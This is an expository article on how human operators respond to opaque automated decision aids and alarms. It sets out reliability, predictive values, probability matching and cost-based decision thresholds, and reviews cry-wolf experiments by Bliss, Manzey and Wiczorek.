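# How people use an automated aid when they cannot see the data behind it

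## What it means to decide with only an aid's answer

An automated decision aid is a device or program that takes in measurements, sorts the situation into one of a few classes and shows the result to a person. The simplest aids, such as smoke detectors and aircraft icing alerts, can only indicate that something is wrong or that nothing is. Because sensors are noisy, an aid will sometimes give an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) and sometimes give none when something is (a miss). The person using the aid, called the operator, usually makes the final decision and is responsible for it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have spent several decades measuring when operators follow such aids and when they overrule them.

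The simplest case to analyse is an operator who has only the aid to go on. For example, a technician must label valves as faulty or sound. A device tests each valve and shows her one word, "faulty" or "sound". She cannot open the valve or see the pressure readings behind the word. She knows that the device is right on 80 of every 100 valves, and that the two possible mistakes are equally serious. For each valve, she enters either the word on the screen or the other one.

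The pressure readings are raw data, meaning the readings, images or other evidence about the individual case that someone could use to judge the aid's answer. An aid that shows its answer without any raw data is opaque. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss call diagnostic aids in general opaque, because operators rarely have access to the data. They add that operators are in the same position when the data are too difficult to interpret. This seems right, since a pressure trace doesn't help a technician who cannot read it. Opacity in this sense doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the device, so an aid that showed only its answer would be opaque even to the engineer who built it.

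### With and without the raw data

Some people at work use aids whose data they cannot see, though this is perhaps less common than in the laboratory. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, give the examples of a remote smoke detector and an icing alert in flight. In their first experiment, 56 students worked at the control station of a simulated chemical plant, where about six containers arrived each minute. A green light meant that the alarm system had approved the product, and a red light meant that it had found the molecular weight too high. Participants had five seconds to click a rework button or let the container pass, and the screen showed no other information about that container's quality. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, appear to describe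 the same experiment, since the number, sex and mean age of the participants all match. The two reports should therefore probably not count as independent evidence.

In a second kind of situation, the operator can look up the raw data, but doing so takes time from another task. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while an aid reported "danger" or "safe" about four photographs from a simulated drone. The students could see only one display at a time, and each switch took half a second. An operator in this position can follow the aid, ignore it, or check the data before deciding. Schuler and Yang call a response "blind" if the operator did not check first and "verified" if they did. For example, a person who leaves the building as soon as the smoke detector sounds complies blindly, while one who looks for a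 fire before leaving has verified the alarm.

In other tasks, the operator sees the raw data on every trial. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed people random patterns of blue and orange dots, with 52% of the dots in one colour and 48% in the other, and asked which colour dominated. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its own judgment alongside the dots. The operator therefore had to combine what she saw with what the aid reported. Participants in Spain and Bliss's own experiment also saw the raw data, in their case a radar image shown for one second before the advice appeared.

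The first situation, in which the technician sees only the device's answer, is the clearest test of how people treat a known probability. Suppose she overrules the device on 20 valves out of 100. If she could also see a pressure trace, she might have done so because the trace gave her good reason to doubt the device, because she misread the trace, or because she overestimates her own judgment. To tell which, an experimenter would have to measure how well she judges valves unaided. Without the trace, none of these explanations applies, because every "faulty" on the screen looks the same and nothing about an individual valve shows whether the device is wrong about it. She has no better grounds for overruling the device on those 20 valves than on any other 20.

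The isolation is not perfect in practice. An operator might disbelieve the stated figure or think the errors follow a pattern. Manzey and colleagues guarded against both. Participants worked through 100 practice trials in which a buzzer marked their wrong decisions, then saw the true counts of right and wrong outputs, and afterwards met those outputs in random order. The researchers concede that they cannot fully exclude guesses based on patterns. They also gave participants a second task, working out orders of chemicals by mental arithmetic, for 1.5 points per correct order. Ignoring an alarm left more time for the arithmetic, so participants could have ignored alarms for a reason unrelated to how they treat probabilities.

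### Reliability, base rate and the two predictive values

"Right on 80 of 100" is the aid's reliability, the share of all its answers that are correct. Reliability alone doesn't show how many answers fall into each of four categories. Hits (true alarms) and correct rejections (true all-clears) are correct answers, while false alarms and misses are errors. The table gives these counts for two batches of valves and for the 100 trials that Schuler and Yang's participants went through.

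| | Valves, half of them faulty | Valves, one in ten faulty | Schuler and Yang's aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 8 | 21 |
| False alarms | 10 | 18 | 9 |
| Misses | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| Correct rejections | 40 | 72 | 59 |
| Base rate | 50% | 10% | 32% |
| Reliability | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 31% | 70% |
| Negative predictive value | 80% | 97% | 84% |

The base rate is how often the event occurs, whatever the aid's answer. The positive predictive value is the share of the aid's alarms that are true, and the negative predictive value is the share of its "nothing wrong" answers that are true:

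positive predictive value = hits / (hits + false alarms)

negative predictive value = correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses)

All three aids in the table are right in 80 of 100 cases. In the first batch of valves, which is the standard valve case, each of the aid's possible answers is also right 80% of the time, so the technician can apply the overall figure to whichever answer she sees. In the second batch, the aid still catches 80% of the faulty valves and clears 80% of the sound ones, but there are so many more sound valves that 18 of its 26 "faulty" answers are wrong. A technician who knew only the overall figure could not tell which batch she was testing.

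The dependence on the base rate follows from Bayes' theorem. Write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate (the share of real events that set off the alarm) and f for the false-alarm rate (the share of non-events that do). Then

positive predictive value = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

As b shrinks, the second term makes up more of the denominator and the positive predictive value falls. Manzey and colleagues used this to build their conditions, keeping one alarm system throughout, with h = 0.8 and f = 0.4, and varying only how often bad containers appeared. As the base rate rose from about 5% to about 80%, the share of alarms that were true rose from 0.1 to 0.9, while the negative predictive value fell from 0.98 to 0.41. Over the same range, the system's overall reliability, bh + (1 − b)(1 − f), rose only from about 61% to 76%. The positive predictive value is therefore the number that matters to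 someone looking at a red light. Some studies of alarms call it "reliability" or "alarm reliability", which makes their figures easy to misread.

### Agreeing with a diagnosis and acting on an alarm

The technician's aid gives a diagnosis, and she must enter a word whatever the diagnosis is. Her agreement rate is the share of all trials on which her answer matches the aid's. In an alarm task, the operator instead either acts or does nothing, and the usual measure is the response rate, the share of alarms on which she acts.

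The response rate and the agreement rate can differ for the same set of decisions. If the technician in the standard case accepts all 50 "sound" answers and 40 of the 50 "faulty" ones, her response rate to "faulty" is 80%, but her agreement rate is 90%. The two tasks also differ in effort. In the container task, acting on a red light took a click on the rework button and another in a menu, while letting the container pass took no action. In the valve task, entering "sound" takes as much work as entering "faulty", so a low agreement rate is harder to attribute to people avoiding effort.

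Researchers also distinguish compliance, which means acting when the aid warns, from reliance, which means holding back when it is silent. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* introduced the distinction after an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, had suggested that trust has two separate dimensions. On a purely rational view, compliance should depend on the aid's positive predictive value and reliance on its negative predictive value. An aid that often misses faults therefore gives the operator reason to doubt its "sound" answers but not its "faulty" ones.

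People roughly follow this division. In a meta-analysis in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) found that blind compliance rose with the positive predictive value (a regression coefficient of 0.74) and blind reliance with the negative predictive value (0.89). But false alarms can also make people use an all-clear less, even when it is still reliable. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had students look for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red or green cue. Changing the negative predictive value did not affect compliance. When only 75% of the red cues were correct, however, the students stopped giving any weight to the green cues, although 90% of those were correct in both conditions. The students could see the image on every trial, so the result may not apply to people who have only the aid's answer.

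### Predicting a light

Psychologists studied how people handle known probabilities long before anyone applied the idea to alarms. In the standard experiment, which dates from the early 1950s, a green or a red light comes on in each of many trials, and the participant has to predict which. *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) uses an example in which green comes on in 70% of trials and red in 30%. The sequence has no pattern to find because it is serially independent (the last outcome has no bearing on the next) and stationary (the probabilities stay the same throughout).

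Maximizing means choosing the answer with the best expected result on every trial. If green is correct on about 70% of trials and every correct prediction pays the same, a maximizer always predicts green. Probability matching means choosing each answer about as often as it is correct, so a matcher predicts green on about 70% of trials and red on the rest, and gets fewer predictions right. Many people match. *Probability matching in risky choice* (Newell, Koehler and colleagues, 2012) refers to hundreds of experiments that have found probability matching.

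In the early experiments, participants had to learn the probabilities by watching the lights, so their red guesses may have been a way of exploring. Koehler and James describe a later version in which players had nothing to learn as they went, because they made all ten guesses before anyone lifted a cup. The game used ten pairs of cups, each with one green cup, one red cup, and a dollar coin under one of them. For each pair, a roll of a ten-sided die with seven green faces and three red ones had decided where the coin went, and the players knew this before they began. The two most common responses were matching, which here means guessing green seven times and red three times, and maximizing, which means guessing green all ten times.

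Matching describes how individuals respond, so a group average can mislead. If eight of ten technicians always agree with the device and two never do, their mean agreement rate is 80%, but none of them is matching. The share of alarms that are true also matters. Manzey and colleagues classed a person as an all-or-none responder (one who acts on every alarm or on none) if at least 90% of her responses to alarms were the same. When 90% of alarms are true, a perfect matcher also meets that criterion, so the two strategies cannot be distinguished. They can still be distinguished when 80% of alarms are true.

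The valve task has the same structure as the light experiment if we treat the technician's choice as a prediction about the device. Entering the word on the screen amounts to predicting that the device is right about this valve, and entering the other word amounts to predicting that it is wrong. The device is right on 80% of valves, just as the light is green on 70% of trials, and she cannot tell in advance which valves those will be. Maximizing means agreeing with the device every time, while matching means agreeing on about 80 valves in 100 and overruling it on the other 20. Bartlett and McCarley make this connection explicitly, and cite the alarm experiments of Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) and the diagnosis experiments of Wiegmann (2002) as cases of matching by operators without raw data.

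The two tasks still differ on the surface. The lights come with no suggestion, whereas the technician has an answer in front of her and must visibly contradict it to match. This might push people towards agreeing, although those who feel responsible for the outcome may lean somewhat the other way.

The comparison also needs a small correction when the two predictive values differ, because the operator then faces two lights with different odds. Suppose an aid has the counts in Schuler and Yang's table, but the operator cannot see the photographs. An operator who matched the aid's overall reliability, whichever answer it gave, would agree with about 24 of its 30 alarms and 56 of its 70 all-clears. One who matched each predictive value separately would agree with 21 and 59. Both would agree with the aid on 80 of 100 trials, so telling them apart requires separate counts for alarms and all-clears.

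## When always following the aid is the best policy

Suppose an operator who sees only an opaque aid's answers agrees with a share a of them, and nothing tells her on any trial whether the aid is wrong. If the aid's reliability is r, she can be right in two ways. On ar of the trials she agrees and the aid is right, and on (1 − a)(1 − r) of them she overrules it and it is wrong. Her expected accuracy is the sum:

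accuracy = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

An operator who always agrees with the aid has a = 1, so her accuracy is r. A matcher has a = r, so her accuracy is r² + (1 − r)². The technician whose device is right on 80 of every 100 valves would be correct on 80% of them if she always agreed and 68% if she matched. By matching, she would overrule 20 of the device's answers, correcting about four errors but replacing about 16 right answers with wrong ones. To do better than always agreeing, she would need more than ten of those 20 overrulings to fall on the device's errors.

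Subtracting the matcher's accuracy from r gives

cost of matching = (1 − r)(2r − 1)

Here 1 − r is how often the matcher overrules the aid, and 2r − 1 is how much each overruling lowers her chance of being right, from r to 1 − r. With a better aid, each overruling lowers that chance more, but she overrules less often. The product peaks at r = 0.75, where matching reduces her accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

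| Reliability of the aid | Accuracy if always agreeing | Accuracy if matching | Points lost | Errors per 100 trials, agreeing and matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 52% | 8 | 40 and 48 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 | 25 and 37.5 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 68% | 12 | 20 and 32 |
| 0.93 | 93% | 87% | 6 | 7 and 13 |

A matcher's error rate is 2r(1 − r), which is 2r times the aid's own, so when the aid is good, a small loss in points can mean a large proportional increase in errors. With an aid that is right 93% of the time, like the one in Bartlett and McCarley's dot task, a matcher would lose only six points but make nearly twice as many errors as the aid.

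Many people fall between the two policies, a pattern that *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* calls over-matching. Accuracy rises linearly with the agreement rate a, so each one-point increase in agreement brings the same gain in accuracy. A technician who agrees with the aid on 90 valves in 100 can expect to judge 74 of the 100 correctly.

### The premises of the argument

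The formula favours full agreement whenever r is above one half, but it takes several things for granted. Written out, the argument for always agreeing is:

1. Nothing the operator can see shows when the aid is wrong.
2. She knows the aid's reliability, and it doesn't change.
3. Each of the aid's answers is more likely to be right than wrong.
4. Both kinds of wrong decision cost the same.
5. Her aim is to make as many correct decisions as possible.
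6. Therefore, she should agree with the aid on every trial.

On any given valve, agreeing with the aid is more likely to be correct than disagreeing, so the technician gets the most valves right in total by agreeing every time. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* points out that a matcher, by contrast, sometimes picks the response that her own evidence makes less likely to be correct.

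Experimenters can design laboratory tasks so that most of the premises are true. In the light experiment, for example, the odds stay fixed and the sequence has no pattern. Aids used outside the laboratory often violate at least one premise. Always following the aid can still be the best policy in those cases, because the premises are jointly sufficient for that conclusion but not all of them are necessary.

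### Errors the operator can predict

Suppose the valve-testing device is right 90% of the time on dry days, when four-fifths of the valves arrive, and 40% of the time on damp days. Its overall reliability is still 80%. A technician who knows that damp affects the device should agree with it on dry days and overrule it on damp ones, which makes her right on 84% of valves. Her agreement rate would be 80%, the same as a matcher's, although she is right more often than the device. An agreement rate near the aid's reliability is therefore evidence of a mistake only if the experimenter has ruled out clues like the weather.

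However, a clue should change the technician's answer only if it is real and picks out cases in which the aid is probably wrong. If the device were right on 85% of valves on dry days and 60% on damp days, again 80% overall, she would know to trust it less on damp days. But she should still agree with it then, because it would be right more often than not.

Hospital alarms may offer such clues. For *Nurses’ reactions to alarms in a neonatal intensive care unit*, Bitan, Meyer and colleagues (2004) recorded alarms and treatments in an Israeli hospital for almost 31 hours. An infant's monitor sounded about 17 times an hour on average, and about half of the alarms ended within five seconds. Overall, nurses were hardly more likely to treat an infant after an alarm than at any other time, but they were about twice as likely to do so after longer alarms for heart rate or blood oxygen. They seem to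 have used an alarm's duration as a sign of whether it mattered. Duration could be a useful sign, since a brief alarm could easily come from a slipped sensor, but the study compared alarms with nurses' actions and doesn't establish that longer alarms more often signalled a real problem. The nurses could also look at the infants, so their monitors were not opaque aids.

### Reliability that is unknown or changing

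Operators don't always know how good an aid is. Schuler and Yang gave their participants no figure for the aid's performance, so each person had to estimate it from the feedback they got after every trial.

But an operator for whom both kinds of error are equally bad only needs to know whether the aid is right more than half the time, not its exact accuracy. With a good aid, she can find that out quickly. If a device is right on 80% of valves, the chance that it is right on fewer than five of the first ten is about 0.6%. For a device that is right on 60%, the chance is about 17%, so a short trial could easily mislead her about a mediocre aid. Even then, her uncertainty is a reason to lean toward or away from the aid, not to divide her answers in proportion to its accuracy.

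A stronger defence of mixing is that it helps people learn. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, gives the example of a restaurant customer who may have reason to try an unfamiliar dish because it could be better than the one they know. *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?* reports the psychologist Gallistel's related suggestion that matching is useful in changing environments because it guarantees that a person keeps sampling every option.

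Whether this applies to an aid depends on what feedback the user gets. A diner learns nothing about the dishes she doesn't order. But if the technician finds out after each valve whether her own label was correct, she also learns whether the device was correct, whichever label she entered. She can therefore track its reliability even if she always agrees with it. If it fell to 40%, her best response would be to overrule it every time, which would make her right on 60% of valves.

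The argument for sampling is stronger when only one of the answers leads to feedback. If the factory opens the valves labelled "faulty" and ships the rest, a technician who always agrees with the device will never learn how many faults it misses. It might be worth opening a few of the valves that the device called sound. This would mean fewer correct labels now but better decisions later. The right share to open would depend on how many valves were still to come, and there is no reason to expect it to equal the device's error rate.

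### An alarm that is probably false

An aid can be right most of the time and still give one answer that is usually wrong. For example, an aid might detect 90% of events and give a false alarm on 10% of non-events, in a setting where 5% of cases are events. Among 1,000 cases, it would detect 45 of the 50 events and flag 95 of the 950 non-events. Only 45 of the 140 alarms would be true, a positive predictive value of about 32%, so "no event" would still be the more likely answer after an alarm.

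An operator who always follows the aid will be right in 900 of the 1,000 cases, while one who always answers "no event" will be right in 950. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, she does better by always answering "no event" than by following an aid with 90% reliability. Similarly, in the previous section's batch of valves, where one in ten was faulty, following the device gives 80 correct labels in 100, while calling every valve sound gives 90.

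The operator should therefore check separately whether each predictive value is above one half. With base rate b, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, an alarm is more likely true than false when

bh > (1 − b)f

For the aid in the example, an alarm is more likely to be right than wrong if the base rate is above 10%. The same is true of an all-clear if the base rate is below 90%. Between those limits, always following the aid gives the most correct decisions. Outside them, the operator does best to give the same answer every time. The range narrows as the aid gets less accurate. If an aid classified both events and non-events correctly 60% of the time, always following it would be best only for base rates between 40% and 60%.

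The counts also show why an overall agreement rate can be a poor measure of good judgment. The operator who ignores this aid will still agree with it on 86% of cases, because it gives the all-clear in 860 cases out of 1,000. She could appear to follow the aid most of the time, even though it has no influence on her.

### When the two errors have different costs

Few people would ignore a fire alarm merely because it was more likely false than true. For a decision like this, let p be the positive predictive value. Let C be the net cost of a needless response, meaning how much worse off the operator is if she acts on a false alarm than if she ignores it. Let L be the net loss from ignoring a true alarm, compared with acting on it. Acting on an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and ignoring it has an expected cost of pL. Acting is better when pL is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges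 to

p > C / (C + L)

If C and L are equal, the right-hand side is one half and the rule is the same as before. If 25% of alarms are true, she should act on all of them when L is more than three times C, and on none of them when L is less than three times C.

Both costs have to be net. Repairing a valve that really is faulty also takes time and money, so L is the damage that the repair prevents minus the cost of the repair. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how easily people get this wrong. A widely used set of bank loan data came with a table in which refusing a good customer cost one unit and refusing a bad one cost nothing, even though refusing a loan leaves the bank in the same position either way. The table counted the missed profit as a cost without measuring the other outcomes from the same starting point.

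Doctors have long used the same rule. In Pauker and Kassirer's model for deciding when to treat a patient, B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the resulting threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), which is C/(C + L) with H in place of C and B in place of L. They apply it when no further diagnostic test is available, so the doctor is in much the same position as the operator of an opaque aid. When a further test is available, Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) uses two thresholds, one between withholding treatment and testing, and the other between testing and treating.

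Djulbegovic and colleagues also let the threshold depend on the patient's own values, since two patients may weigh the harm of a treatment differently. The same must be true of alarms. If one operator ignores alarms that are true 32% of the time and another acts on them all, neither has necessarily made a mistake. An experimenter who wants to identify mistakes has to set the value of each outcome, usually in points, and even then the participants may care about something besides the points.

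The rule can also start from the aid's hit and false-alarm rates. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made from noisy evidence, to work out how much evidence an operator should demand before she acts. For an operator with no evidence of her own, their formula reduces to acting on an alarm when

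h / f > (C / L) × (1 − b) / b

*A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) has an example in this form from non-destructive evaluation (NDE), which means inspecting a structure without damaging it. Engineers should repair after a positive signal only if the detection rate is more than 2.11 times the false-alarm rate. The expected cost also depended on when the designer chose for the signal to appear. It was €1.4 million with the best setting and €1.9 million with a setting taken from an earlier publication.

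Following an aid whose alarms are mostly false can still be the best policy when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) suggests that one might count an unnoticed collision as ten times worse than a false alarm. L is then ten times C, and the threshold for acting is 1/11, or about 9%. Alarms from the aid with the 5% base rate are correct 32% of the time, well above that threshold, so the operator should act on them. Its all-clears are wrong only about 0.6% of the time, so the operator should accept those too. In units of C, following the aid through the 1,000 cases gives a total loss of 145, from 95 false alarms and five misses. Ignoring it gives a loss of 500, and acting in every case gives 950.

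For some alarms, the ratio would have to be far larger. Bitan and colleagues cite a count in one intensive care unit in which only eight of 1,455 alarms indicated real danger to the patient. If a nurse had no way to tell real alarms from false ones, responding to all of them would be worthwhile only if ignoring a real danger did more than about 180 times as much harm as a needless response. That may well be true when a life is at stake and a response takes a few seconds, but responding to every alarm is harder to defend when it keeps the nurse from other patients.

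Costs can also vary from one alarm to the next. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a purchase, it loses the full amount if the purchase is fraudulent and gains 2% of the amount if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase when it is above about 4%. A clerk who saw the amounts and received fraud alerts that were true 10% of the time should act on the alerts for large purchases and ignore those for small ones. Her response rate would fall between zero and 100%, even though she was maximizing in every case.

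### Why a mixture of answers doesn't help

If the costs are the same for every alarm and nothing distinguishes the true ones, the best response to one alarm is the best response to all of them. An operator who acts on 25% of such alarms gets, on average, a quarter of the result of acting on all of them plus three-quarters of the result of acting on none. This weighted average lies between the two results, so no mixture can beat the better of the two pure policies. Icard shows more generally that the expected value of a random choice is the average of the options' expected values, weighted by how often the person picks each one. Mixing does equally well only when the two policies tie. For example, if 25% of alarms are true and L is exactly three times C, every response rate has the same expected cost, so matching does as well as any other policy.

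Icard also describes situations in which this reasoning fails, such as playing against an opponent who learns the policy. In rock-paper-scissors, such an opponent beats any predictable choice, so playing all three at random is better. A similar problem could arise with an aid if its errors depended on how people used it. For example, if smugglers discovered that guards never search a bag that the scanner has cleared, they would look for ways to pass the scanner, and its all-clears would become less reliable. Searching some cleared bags at random might then be sensible. The valves in the technician's tray don't respond to her policy, so she has no such reason to depart from the aid.

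The reasoning can also fail if costs don't add up linearly. In Icard's example, a driver will meet 35 stop signs at empty intersections, each with a 10% chance that a police officer is watching. A ticket costs 20 units. Wear on the car compounds, so stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip three, at an expected cost of about 27.1 units, compared with 28.1 for always stopping and 71 for never stopping. This mixture beats both pure policies, though it is only slightly better than always stopping. The driver needs to randomize only if she cannot remember how often she has already stopped. In that case, skipping each sign with a probability of 10% is better than either pure policy.

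Something similar could apply to nurses. Bitan and colleagues estimate that a nurse responsible for three infants hears an alarm from at least one of them about 19% of the time, and that if she responded to every alarm, she could hardly do anything that takes more than a few seconds. The first few needless responses in an hour may barely disrupt her work, but the twentieth could make her miss a feed or a scheduled measurement. Her best response rate might therefore be somewhere between zero and 100%. It would depend on her workload, and any match with the share of alarms that are true would be a coincidence.

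People may also dislike always agreeing with the aid because it leaves the operator with nothing to contribute. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) measures this contribution in an industrial case where an alert signals to a control room operator that a milk container is empty. The alert is so often correct, and a needless trip to inspect the container costs so much (750 shekels), that she should always comply without inspecting, even if she suspects that the alert is false. The alert then completely determines what she does, so her measured responsibility for the outcome is zero. An employer who finds this uncomfortable could give her better information or automate the decision. If she overruled some alerts at random, the alert would no longer completely determine her actions, but almost every overruling would lead to a wasted trip.

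## How people respond to alarms that are often false

After many false alarms, people tend to respond to new ones more slowly or less often. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz used the name for his book on false alarms in the early 1980s. Manzey and colleagues cite analyses that trace a significant number of accidents in aviation and process control to inappropriate responses to alarms.

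The cry-wolf effect is not always a mistake. If few alarms are true and missing a real problem does little enough harm, the best policy is to ignore every alarm. Many people instead act on some alarms and ignore others that look exactly the same, which is harder to justify.

Some researchers have measured the effect by timing people's responses. Manzey and colleagues summarize a 1995 experiment by Getty, Swets, Pickett and Gonthier, in which most responses were quick when at least 39% of the warnings were true. Responses were clearly slower when only 25% were true, the lowest share in the experiment. But a slow response could come from doubting the warning or from finishing something else first, so the share of alarms that people act on is better evidence of the policy they are following.

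### The experiment with 138 students

The best-known measurement of response rates comes from James Bliss's doctoral work at the University of Central Florida. In a later profile, Bliss recalls that he followed Breznitz's lead and studied how people react to unreliable alarms while busy with another task. The results appear in his 1993 dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, and in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995). Both describe 138 students and give the same main result, so they almost certainly describe one experiment.

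The students worked on a demanding psychomotor task, which required coordinated movement as well as attention, while alarms went off. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. The article calls this share the alarms' "reliability", but it is their positive predictive value. Each alarm had low, medium or high urgency, shown by a green, yellow or red light respectively and a sound of matching urgency from civilian aircraft cockpits.

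In a group of 138 students, about 90% matched their response rates to the share of alarms that were true. The rest were all-or-none responders who, according to Manzey and colleagues, acted on every alarm when 75% were true and on none when 25% were true.

The two accounts differ on the design. In the dissertation, students alternated between two main tasks over three blocks, whereas the article has one main task and two blocks. Perhaps the article covers only part of the data. The abstracts also leave out several details that affect how much we can conclude:

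- the response rates in each condition
- the points, if any, for right and wrong responses
- what the students knew about the alarms beforehand
- the rule for classing someone as a matcher

The classification rule matters most for the 90% figure. Since the two groups together account for nearly everyone, the matching group may contain all the students who acted on some alarms and not others. A student who acted on 40% of the alarms when 75% were true would then count as a matcher, even though those rates are far apart. Manzey and colleagues report that students ignored a larger proportion of alarms as the share of true alarms fell. Matching would produce this trend, but so would many other ways of responding to alarms.

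The 10% figure also depends on the rule used to classify responders. Suppose each student had heard 20 alarms, 75% of them true, and had acted on each one with a probability of 75%. About 9% of the students would have acted on at least 18 of the 20 by chance. Under the 90% criterion that Manzey and colleagues used in their own experiment, those students would have counted as all-or-none responders, even though they were all matching. Such errors would be rarer with more alarms or a stricter criterion.

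It would also help to know whether the students learned from experience to expect false alarms, as the villagers in the fable do. If the experimenters told them at the start that 25% of the alarms would be true, a low response rate might reflect that figure rather than any experience of false alarms.

### What a response costs

A student's response rate may have depended on more than whether she believed the alarms, so a student who acted on 25% of them did not necessarily believe a quarter of them. Each response took attention away from the main task, so she could ignore an alarm that she thought was probably true if the main task mattered more to her at that moment. She could also act on one that she thought was probably false, because responding was easy and a miss might be serious. She may also have been too busy to answer some alarms in time.

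The cost threshold from the previous section can include the main task. Let D be what the operator gains by acting on a true alarm, and F what she loses by acting on a false one, in both cases leaving out the main task. Let T be the loss on the main task from any response, whether the alarm is true or false. The net cost of a needless response is then F + T, and the net loss from ignoring a true alarm is D − T. She should act when the share of true alarms is greater than

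(F + T) / (F + D)

T cancels in the denominator, so the threshold rises steadily as the main task becomes more demanding or important. If T is larger than D, she should ignore the alarms even if they are all true.

The next table shows how many correct decisions an operator can expect from 100 alarms under three policies. It leaves out the main task and treats the two kinds of error as equally bad.

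| Share of alarms that are true | Acting on every alarm | Matching | Ignoring every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 62.5 | 75 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 75% | 75 | 62.5 | 25 |

When half of the alarms are true, every policy does equally well, so on these assumptions the students who matched in that condition lost nothing by it. In the other two conditions, matching does worse than the better extreme and much better than the worse one. An all-or-none responder who ignored every alarm when 75% were true would be right only 25% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a matcher. Extreme responding is therefore the more rational strategy, as Manzey and colleagues call it, only if the person chooses the right extreme. The all-or-none responders in the experiment chose the right one in both conditions, if both kinds of error were equally bad.

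Whether the students should have acted on every alarm or ignored every alarm depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If ignoring a true alarm is four times as bad as responding needlessly, responding is worthwhile when more than 20% of alarms are true, and the students should have acted on every alarm in all three conditions. If responding needlessly is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 80%, and they should have ignored every alarm. Nobody can work out how much the matchers lost without knowing how the task was scored.

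Another possibility is that the matchers lost nothing by responding to only some alarms. Their threshold, T, probably varied from moment to moment as the main task got harder and easier. A student who acted on alarms in quiet moments and ignored them in busy ones would have had an intermediate response rate while making the best choice each time. As the share of true alarms rose, it would have exceeded her threshold in more of those moments, so she would have responded more often. If her thresholds happened to be spread evenly between zero and 100%, her response rate would have equalled the share of true alarms. Such an even spread would be quite a coincidence and seems unlikely to explain all 124 matchers, but the mixture of responses alone doesn't prove that they were making mistakes.

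### An alarm task with a known score

In the container task described earlier, participants had only a red or green light to go on, and their responses can be checked against a known score. Wiczorek and Manzey gave participants two points for each correct decision about a container and took away two for each wrong one. A correct decision was therefore worth four points more than either kind of error, so D and F were both 4, and the threshold for acting on an alarm was (4 + T)/8.

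If responding to an alarm had meant losing one whole chemical order, worth 1.5 points, the threshold would have been about 69%. Participants probably lost less than that, since responding took little more than a button click and they had 15 seconds for each order. The best policy was then to act on every alarm in groups where 70% or 90% were true, and ignore every alarm in groups where 10% or 30% were true. With 50% true alarms, ignoring them all was best by a small margin.

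Participants came close to this policy when 70% or 90% of alarms were true, acting on more than 90% of alarms in both groups. In the other groups, the average response rate was close to the share of alarms that participants believed to be true. This lost them points. Someone who matched exactly when 30% of alarms were true would earn about 32 points per 100 alarms, compared with 80 for ignoring them all, and would also have less time for the chemical orders. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that operators were trying to maximize their expected value. This explanation fits the results for the 70% and 90% groups, but not those for the 10% and 30% groups.

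People also differed in ways the averages don't show. Manzey and colleagues found that when half or fewer of the alarms were true, most participants used one of two strategies, both of which left many alarms unanswered. The average response rates are therefore weak evidence that individuals matched.

Participants also slightly misjudged how often the alarms were true. After the 100 practice trials, they estimated how many of the system's answers had been right and wrong. On average, they underestimated the share of true alarms when it was 70% or 90% and overestimated it when it was 10%. The overestimate would make some responses to rarely true alarms more understandable. But it doesn't explain mixing, because a maximizer with a mistaken estimate would still treat every alarm the same way as long as the cost of responding stayed the same.

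Many researchers explain the cry-wolf effect by a loss of trust, but Wiczorek and Manzey's results make this doubtful, at least for alarms that nobody can check. They cite Bliss, who argued in 2003 that ignoring alarms could be a clear sign of mistrust. In their own study, participants' trust ratings were lowest when 50% of the alarms were true and higher at both ends of the range. Participants acted on fewer alarms when nearly all were false than when half were, yet they rated their trust higher. The researchers suspect that participants were rating how predictable the alarms were. An alarm that is false 90% of the time is predictable because it usually means that nothing is wrong.

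The correlations are consistent with this. Across participants, response rates correlated at 0.65 with the perceived share of true alarms and at 0.35 with trust. The perceived share predicted responses directly, not through trust. The study had only 56 participants and measured trust in alarms with a single rating scale, so it can't settle whether trust matters in other settings. But it does show that people can ignore alarms without reporting a corresponding drop in trust.

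### How common all-or-none responders are

All-or-none responders seem to be much more common in some experiments than in others. Bliss reviewed several of his own studies in *An Investigation of Extreme Alarm Response Patterns in Laboratory Experiments* (2003). According to Manzey and colleagues, he found that between zero and 12% of participants responded this way when they had information with which to check an alarm, and up to 52% did when they had none.

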